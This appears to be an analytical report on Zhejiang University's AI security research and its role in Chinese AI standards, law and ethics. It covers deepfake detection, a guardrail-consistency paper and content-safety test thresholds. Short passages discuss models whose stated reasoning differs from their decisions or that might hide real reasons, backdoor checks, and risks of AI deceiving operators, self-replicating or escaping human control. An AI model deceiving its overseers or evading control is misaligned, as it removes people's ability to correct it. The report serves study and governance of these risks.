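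Real data have many more than two features, which makes the shortage worse. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) points out that Kuang's method, called DWR, and a related one, SRDO, try to separate all features from each other, including those that belong together. A wolf's ears and muzzle both help to identify it and naturally occur together, so breaking that link wastes data. Both methods therefore need an enormous number of examples. DWR also removes only linear correlation, so one feature could still depend on the square of another. *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) describes StableNet, a version for deep networks that also handles non-linear links.

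*Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) cites a proof that, with unlimited data, a linear regression on suitably weighted examples gives unstable features a coefficient of zero, even if the true relationship is not linear. The proof assumes that the stable relationship exists and that someone has already separated the features. A photograph provides only pixels, and if a network's internal features mix shape and snow, weighting the examples can't separate them.

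Weighting also doesn't correct wrong labels, which matter most when the aim is fairness. In a model that decides on loans, the applicant's income corresponds to the wolf's shape and the applicant's sex to the snow. Weighting could stop the model from using sex as a stand-in for income. But if the bank's past decisions discriminated against women with the same income as men, the labels themselves depend on sex, and a model trained on the weighted data would still learn to discriminate.

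### AIcert and DFscan

The key laboratory has built two platforms from its research on testing. AIcert, the more general one, inspects an AI system at five levels: the quality of its data, the safety of its algorithm, the trained model, the software framework it runs on and the finished system. Checking all five is sensible because a carefully trained model can still run on vulnerable software. According to 杭州高新区(滨江)区块链与数据安全研究院, the Binjiang institute, demonstration users include the train maker CRRC Zhuzhou, Hangzhou's "City Brain" and a national supercomputing centre in Jinan.

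A list of users shows that organisations were willing to install the platform, but not how well it finds faults. The institute's account gives no detection rates or false alarm rates. The State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security reports that AIcert won an "excellent case" award at a Chinese Institute of Electronics conference in July 2024, but this outside recognition does not measure the platform's accuracy. In a simple trial, an outsider could plant known flaws in some models, leave others clean, and count how many AIcert identified, but no such trial seems to have been made public. The same caution applies as with DeepSec, because a platform that tests with weak attacks will pass weak models.

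DFscan detects faked images and video. When a user uploads a file, the platform cuts video into frames and crops the faces, and several groups of detection models score the result. DFscan takes a weighted sum of the scores within each group, then combines the groups into one confidence figure. A higher figure means the file is more likely to be genuine. DFscan compares this figure with a threshold set at the "equal error rate", the point where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine files it wrongly flags.

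DFscan can use genuine pictures of well-known people as a reference. Face recognition software converts a face into a list of numbers, and the team found that the numbers for a faked face tend to differ from those for the real one, even when the two look identical to a viewer. This should help most with politicians and celebrities, and least with the private individuals whom fraudsters impersonate on video calls.

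The State Key Laboratory of Blockchain and Data Security (2024) reported two of its own tests of DFscan when it announced the platform. DFscan beat several open-source detectors on 20,000 images from public face-swapping collections. Its average accuracy exceeded 90 percent on output from image and video generators, including Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's Sora. The first test is less convincing because the team also built the platform on public collections of this kind, and the announcement doesn't make clear how the team kept training and test images apart. The second test is from May 2024, and generators have improved a great deal since. The team won a first prize in a national competition on synthetic audio and video, which is better evidence than its own tests, but there seems to be no published outside evaluation of DFscan itself.

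Elsewhere in the university, 贝, 娄 and colleagues, mostly from the software and computer science schools, built a collection of 434,727 samples of real and faked Chinese face video and tested 16 detectors on it. Accuracy stayed below 85 percent for detectors that used only the picture and below 70 percent for those that also used sound. When the team moved detectors between collections, performance changed by 19.6 percent on average. DFscan may well do better than these detectors, but a detector's score on familiar data is clearly a poor guide to its score on new data.

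Even 90 percent accuracy would be low for some of DFscan's intended uses. If 10 of every 1,000 videos are fake, and DFscan misjudges 10 percent of the fakes and 10 percent of the genuine videos, it would catch nine fakes and wrongly flag 99 genuine videos. Only about one alarm in twelve would be correct, which may be acceptable for choosing which videos a person should look at. The laboratory lists among its partners police units and Tencent's messaging service QQ, for which the false alarm rate matters at least as much as the accuracy.

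### ConsisGuard

Some chatbot filters are language models, called guardrails, which check both requests and answers. Recent ones sometimes write out their reasoning before they decide. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) noticed that the reasoning and the decision don't always agree. A guardrail may describe a request as dangerous and then label it safe. The team came from Alibaba, Zhejiang University and Huzhou Normal University. It included Ren Kui, Chu Zhixuan and Zhang Ningyu, and combined Zhejiang's researchers in security and knowledge editing.

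ConsisGuard trains a guardrail in two stages. In the first, a larger teacher model receives a written safety policy, a text and the correct label, and explains why the policy leads to that label. Automatic judges score whether the explanation applies the policy properly and whether the label follows from it. Only high-scoring examples go into the training data.

In the second stage, Wang and colleagues used causal tracing, the technique behind locate-then-edit methods, to find which attention heads (components that move information between words) matter for the reasoning and which matter for the decision. They then trained the model to keep the activity of both sets close to the pattern seen in consistent examples. This is meant to make the reasoning drive the decision, instead of only sounding as if it did.

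They tested the result on ten public benchmarks, using F1, a score that combines how many harmful texts a guardrail catches with how many of its alarms are right:

| Guardrail | Average F1 on requests | Average F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 7 billion parameters | 69.94 | 68.05 |
| GuardReasoner, 8 billion | 80.82 | 81.22 |
| ConsisGuard, first stage only, 7 billion | 81.10 | 80.78 |
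| ConsisGuard, both stages, 7 billion | 81.58 | 81.65 |

ConsisGuard beats GuardReasoner, the strongest earlier system in the comparison, by less than one point on both measures. Most of its improvement over the base model comes from the first stage, a careful version of a familiar technique. The second stage, which is the new idea, adds 0.48 points on requests and 0.87 on answers. Gains this small would need repeated training runs to confirm, although the second stage also helped slightly in a version with 3 billion parameters. The result for the smallest model may be more useful in practice. With half a billion parameters, it improved from 37.37 to 76.59 on requests, and a guardrail that small takes little compute to run on every message.

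The evidence on consistency is mixed. ConsisGuard raised the consistency score, but DPO, a standard method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, raised it more, to 9.65 on requests compared with ConsisGuard's 9.36. Wang and colleagues argue that DPO improves only surface consistency, and it did catch slightly less harmful content than ConsisGuard. However, automatic judges assigned the scores, and the researchers accept that more human checking would help. They also tested only single text exchanges, not agents that take actions over many steps, although current models do a growing share of their work as such agents.

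### The university in surveys of Chinese AI safety

ConsisGuard comes closer than the university's other tools to addressing a central question in frontier AI safety: whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. But it addresses this for a filter that reads other people's text, not for a capable model that might hide its real reasons.

That difference helps to explain why the best-known outside survey, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), does not discuss Zhejiang University by name. In it, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, identified 11 key Chinese research groups. To qualify, a group needed a senior researcher with at least three papers on frontier AI safety in about a year. Most of the groups were in Beijing and Shanghai, at institutions such as Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

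The survey's scope put Zhejiang at a disadvantage. Concordia AI left out safety research on smaller models and most AI security, such as the protection of data and of model weights. This excluded the university's work on ultrasonic commands and misspelled film reviews, and much of its work on stable learning. Other areas of its research were within scope, including attacks on frontier models, deepfake detection with large models and methods for making a model "unlearn" harmful knowledge. Zhejiang's absence from the survey is therefore weak evidence of the quality of its research, but it does suggest that few of its senior staff were then publishing regularly on the most capable models.

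The list is also old. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. The monthly average in the 2024 survey was nearly 15. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced a new edition of the survey in July 2026. With output growing this fast, papers such as ConsisGuard could easily have changed the university's position.

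The university's best-known work still includes little on loss of control or deceptive models. AIcert checks data, software and models for faults, DFscan scans for fraud by people, and SafeEdit and ConsisGuard deal with harmful text. Other Chinese groups began studying loss of control and deceptive models earlier. By 2024, researchers at Tianjin University had built OpenEval, which tests language models for power-seeking, self-awareness and willingness to cooperate with other AI systems.

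## What part does it play in China's AI standards, law and ethics?

### From technical document to national standard

Zhejiang University's influence on AI governance is easiest to trace in technical standards. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issues most of China's standards on AI security. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.

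TC260's work on generative AI shows how it operates. In 2023 the government issued interim measures on generative AI, which require many providers of services offered to the public, such as chatbots, to file with the regulator. The measures contain little detail, so TC260 set out what a service must achieve to be safe. It circulated a preliminary draft in October 2023 and published the technical document, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. A draft national standard followed that May. The final standard, GB/T 45654-2025, came out on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November.

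The "T" in the number means the standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but in practice companies have little choice about following it. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China (2025), explains that providers must submit supporting material when they register, including their banned keyword lists and test questions.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists Zhejiang University fourth among 35 drafting organisations, after a state standards institute, the national computer emergency response centre and a Beijing laboratory. The Standardization Administration of China's 2025 national standard of the same name lists it third of 41. No other university comes ahead of it on either list. Ren Kui and Qin Zhan are among the main drafters of both documents, while Wang Zhibo is listed only for the first and Yang Ziqi only for the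 second. The lists give no affiliations, but all four names match staff at Ren's school.

Many of the other organisations drafting the standard are companies that have to meet it, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Ant and, in 2025, DeepSeek. Their help is useful because they know what they can measure, but they also have an interest in easy tests. Academic drafters could counter that interest, although Ren's funders include Alibaba, Ant and Huawei.

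A drafting list doesn't show who wrote which clause, but the changes between the two versions offer a hint. In 2024 the examples of attacks that providers had to watch for were denial of service, cross-site scripting and injection, all familiar from ordinary web security. The 2025 examples are injection, data theft and adversarial attacks. The national standard also adds regular checks for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, with machine unlearning as one suggested remedy. Ren's colleagues work on several of these subjects, but so do researchers at Fudan and Tsinghua, which are also on the list.

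### What the standard tests

The first main test concerns training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, a provider must check a random sample of its content. If more than 5 percent contains "illegal and unhealthy information", the provider may not collect from that source. The provider repeats the check after collection, with the same limit.

A source that passes can still contain a good deal of banned material, so the provider must also filter all its data before training. Assessors then check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. An automatic check covers at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that sample must be acceptable.

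The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them at random and judge the model's answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 for an automatic check with keywords or classifiers. The model's answers pass if at least 90 percent in each sample show none of the listed risks.

| Category of risk | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography |
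| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, disclosure of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, answers that don't help |

Political censorship falls mainly in the first category, whose bans on inciting subversion, harming the national image and undermining national unity let the state treat criticism of the government as a safety fault. The category also includes terrorism and violence, which companies in other countries filter too. Ordinary law also covers most of the discrimination, commercial and personal risks. Only the two risks in the last category concern the technical quality of an answer. The standard covers protection against attackers separately from the 31 risks.

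CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. In its introduction, CSET judged that the draft was mainly about content the Communist Party finds objectionable, including pornography and copyright infringement as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power.

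A provider whose model refuses all political questions would fail a separate test. This test uses at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. The second set includes questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", which the model has to answer without breaking the rules on core values.

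Like DeepSec's averages, the 90 percent mark is weak because it combines very different failures in one figure. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 on terrorism and extremism, so a model that gave a dangerous answer to every one of them would lose about 2.5 percentage points and could still pass easily. The refusal test might not reveal the problem either, since only 20 of its 500 forbidden questions have to cover terrorism. A minimum score for each risk would fix this. Providers also write the questions themselves, so they have little reason to look for the hardest ones, although registration lets the regulator inspect the bank.

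### Labels for AI-generated content

In 2025 China also introduced GB 45438-2025, a standard for labelling AI-generated content. It took effect on 1 September and, unlike GB/T 45654, is mandatory. The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) requires both labels that people can notice and hidden labels that software can read.

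The lettering of a visible label on an image must be at least 5 percent as high as the image's shortest side. A video must show its label at the start for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The hidden label is a field in the file's metadata that identifies the company that generated the content and gives a code for whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated.

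Metadata is easy to lose because a screenshot doesn't keep it. A digital watermark in the image itself can survive better, but the standard makes watermarks optional. The code for suspected content also implies that someone has to detect unlabeled fakes, which is a task for tools such as the key laboratory's DFscan.

It is uncertain whether the university helped write this standard. The preface says the Cyberspace Administration's parent office proposed it and lists no drafters. The key laboratory (区块链与数据安全全国重点实验室) announced it on its news page as the country's first mandatory national standard on AI. Any claim that the university took part therefore rests on the laboratory's own account.

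The university's part in a related industry standard, T/CFEII 0024-2025, is much clearer. The standard, *Labeling management capability requirements for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), comes from CFEII, the national federation for the electronics and information industry. It lists the university third among 19 drafting organisations and the university's Binjiang institute fourth. Qin Zhan is among the drafters, as is Lu Li, who shares a name with a researcher at the key laboratory.

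This standard covers how well a company manages its labels, in 20 capabilities grouped into five areas. An appendix suggests a way to score them. If a company meets X of the requirements for one capability, partly meets Y and fails Z, its score is

(X + 0.5Y) / (X + Y + Z)

A company that meets three requirements, partly meets one and fails one would score 3.5/5, or 0.7. The method then averages the capability scores within each area, and averages the area scores to give a mark out of 100. With equal weights, a company could in theory score zero for the technical work of adding, detecting, transferring and tracing labels and still get 80. The standard sets no pass mark, so the score is more useful for finding weak points than for certifying a company.

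### The missing extreme risks

TC260-003 asked providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. AI Safety in China reports that both the draft and final versions of the national standard omitted this passage. The newsletter criticizes the finished standards for addressing the harms of today's deployed models but not emerging risks from the most capable ones.

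The deletion had a limited practical effect because the passage set no test or threshold. But the resulting standard gives detailed numbers for defamation and none for self-replication, and a company could follow every clause without learning anything about whether its model might deceive its operators.

TC260 covers extreme risks in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025, with finer risk categories and a system for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The framework warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also discusses loss of human control and recommends "circuit breakers" for extreme situations.

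The framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer find that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and they expect it to remain so. They also think China is likely to turn guidance into binding standards faster than the United States. Ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

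It isn't clear whether Zhejiang University helped with the framework. The framework's acknowledgements include universities, but Sheehan and Singer name only Alibaba and Huawei as contributors besides the two issuing bodies. There is also no good evidence that the university belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes as a pivotal development for the governance of frontier AI in China. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new international body, WAIO, will replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

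The university is one of twelve issuers of a July 2025 white paper on AI safety governance. China Unicom's *人工智能安全治理白皮书（2025）* (2025) lists it ninth, after eight companies. White papers are not binding, and issuing one jointly is weaker evidence of influence than being listed near the top of a national standard.

### Law and the courts

At Guanghua Law School, Li Wenlong has taken up the same problem of labelling from the legal side. In a summary of his argument, Li (2026), in *AI-Generated Content Authentication Requires Cross-Border, Cross-Platform Cooperation on Content Labelling*, distinguishes four ways to identify AI-generated content:

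- Pattern detection looks for traces that a generator leaves in its output.
- Retrieval compares a file with a store of content that AI systems have already produced.
- Provenance records a file's origin in its metadata.
- Watermarking hides a signal in the content itself.

Li observes that regulators mostly combine provenance and watermarking. China, the United States, the European Union and Brazil all have rules but emphasise different things, and international bodies have struggled to lead. C2PA, an industry standard for provenance, has faced technical problems and political resistance. He concludes that countries and platforms need to cooperate on labels.

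His case is strong for files that cross borders, because a Chinese metadata field is of little use on a foreign platform that doesn't check for it. His case is weaker for some of the harms he hopes to reduce, such as AI "hallucinations", or confident false statements. A label can show that a model wrote a text, but readers still have to find out which sentences are wrong.

The best-known ideas for a general AI law come from outside Zhejiang University. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, another drafter of GB/T 45654, led an expert group that proposed such a law. The State Council promised a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan referred only to advancing legislative work. According to AI Safety in China, Zhang thinks the government is changing its approach rather than stalling, and will fit AI into many existing laws before attempting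 a comprehensive one.

Zhang and He Jiaxin want to exempt developers of open-source models from liability if they publish risk assessments, build in safeguards and repair flaws that users report. They would limit the exemption to non-profit use, so it might not cover Alibaba and DeepSeek, two Hangzhou companies that release open models.

Zhejiang's engineers have done its most concrete work on AI in courts. In 2020 Kuang Kun, Wu Fei and colleagues, including researchers at Alibaba, published a method for drafting the part of a civil judgment that gives the court's reasons. People tend to sue when they expect to win, so most past judgments support the plaintiff. A model trained on them learns to favour the plaintiff even when the facts support the defendant.

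One component of their system writes reasons for accepting a claim, another writes reasons for rejecting it, and a third predicts which outcome fits the case. This reduces the bias towards plaintiffs but, as with the bank's loan decisions, it can't correct unfairness in the past judgments.

In 2023 the university, Alibaba and the Shanghai company UniDT released a legal language model called 智海-录问 (wisdomInterrogatory). It was meant to give the public legal information and help courts work faster. Both uses depend on correct citations, and a judge who has to check every citation may save little time.

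### Wu Fei on ethics and teaching

Wu Fei has also spent much of his time on AI education. He wrote a textbook on AI models and algorithms and helped to start "AI+X", a short programme that teaches AI to students of other subjects at several eastern Chinese universities. He thinks AI should be part of a general education, not only a specialism for computer scientists. From 2024, the university made an introductory AI course compulsory for new undergraduates.

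The university's 2024 guide to AI literacy, from a teaching centre that Wu heads, treats literacy as a combination of knowledge, ability, values and "human-centred" ethics, with ethics as the foundation. Few people would object to a general commitment to put people first, but it doesn't settle whether an engineer building a content filter under GB/T 45654 should follow the law or serve users' interests if the two conflict.

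### Brain-computer interfaces

The university's work on brain-computer interfaces raises more specific ethical questions. Its researchers have steered rats with electrodes implanted in their brains. A pulse in an area that processes touch from the whiskers prompts the animal to turn, and a pulse in the reward pathway encourages it to keep going. In 2016 a team that included Pan Gang and Wu Zhaohui compared six rats in 14 mazes with and without a computer's guidance. The guided rats did better than the unguided rats or the computer alone. In 2019 Pan and colleagues let a person steer a rat by imagining movements, which a computer read from signals on the person's scalp.

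In January 2020 the university announced that a 72-year-old man, paralysed after a car accident, had moved a robotic arm with signals from electrodes in his brain. He used the arm to shake hands and drink. It was the first case of its kind in China, although American researchers had reported similar results in 2012.

Critics can object that surgery harms the rats, and that stimulating the reward pathway changes what an animal wants, which is arguably a deeper form of control than a lead or a cage. Defenders can reply that the rats respond to reward and not pain, and that learning how to stimulate the brain could help restore touch to people with artificial limbs. These are better reasons for basic research on stimulation than for using rats as remote-controlled vehicles, for example to search collapsed buildings.

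The case for the patient's operation is much stronger because he could consent and stood to regain some independence. Some concerns remain even with consent, because implants can cause infection, their signals often weaken over the years, and a patient may come to rely on equipment that nobody maintains after the study ends. In February 2024 China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for this research that call for informed consent and ethical review and favour restoring lost abilities over enhancing healthy people.

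### Wu Zhaohui at Bletchley Park

Wu Zhaohui, who worked on the rat experiments, was president of the university from 2015 to 2022 and then became a vice-minister of science and technology. In that post, he led China's delegation in November 2023 to the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. He told the meeting that all countries, whatever their size, have an equal right to develop and use AI. China joined the United States, Britain and others in a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

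Wu, a Zhejiang computer scientist who reached a senior post in AI diplomacy, spoke at Bletchley for the Chinese government. His role there doesn't mean the university had a part in the declaration.
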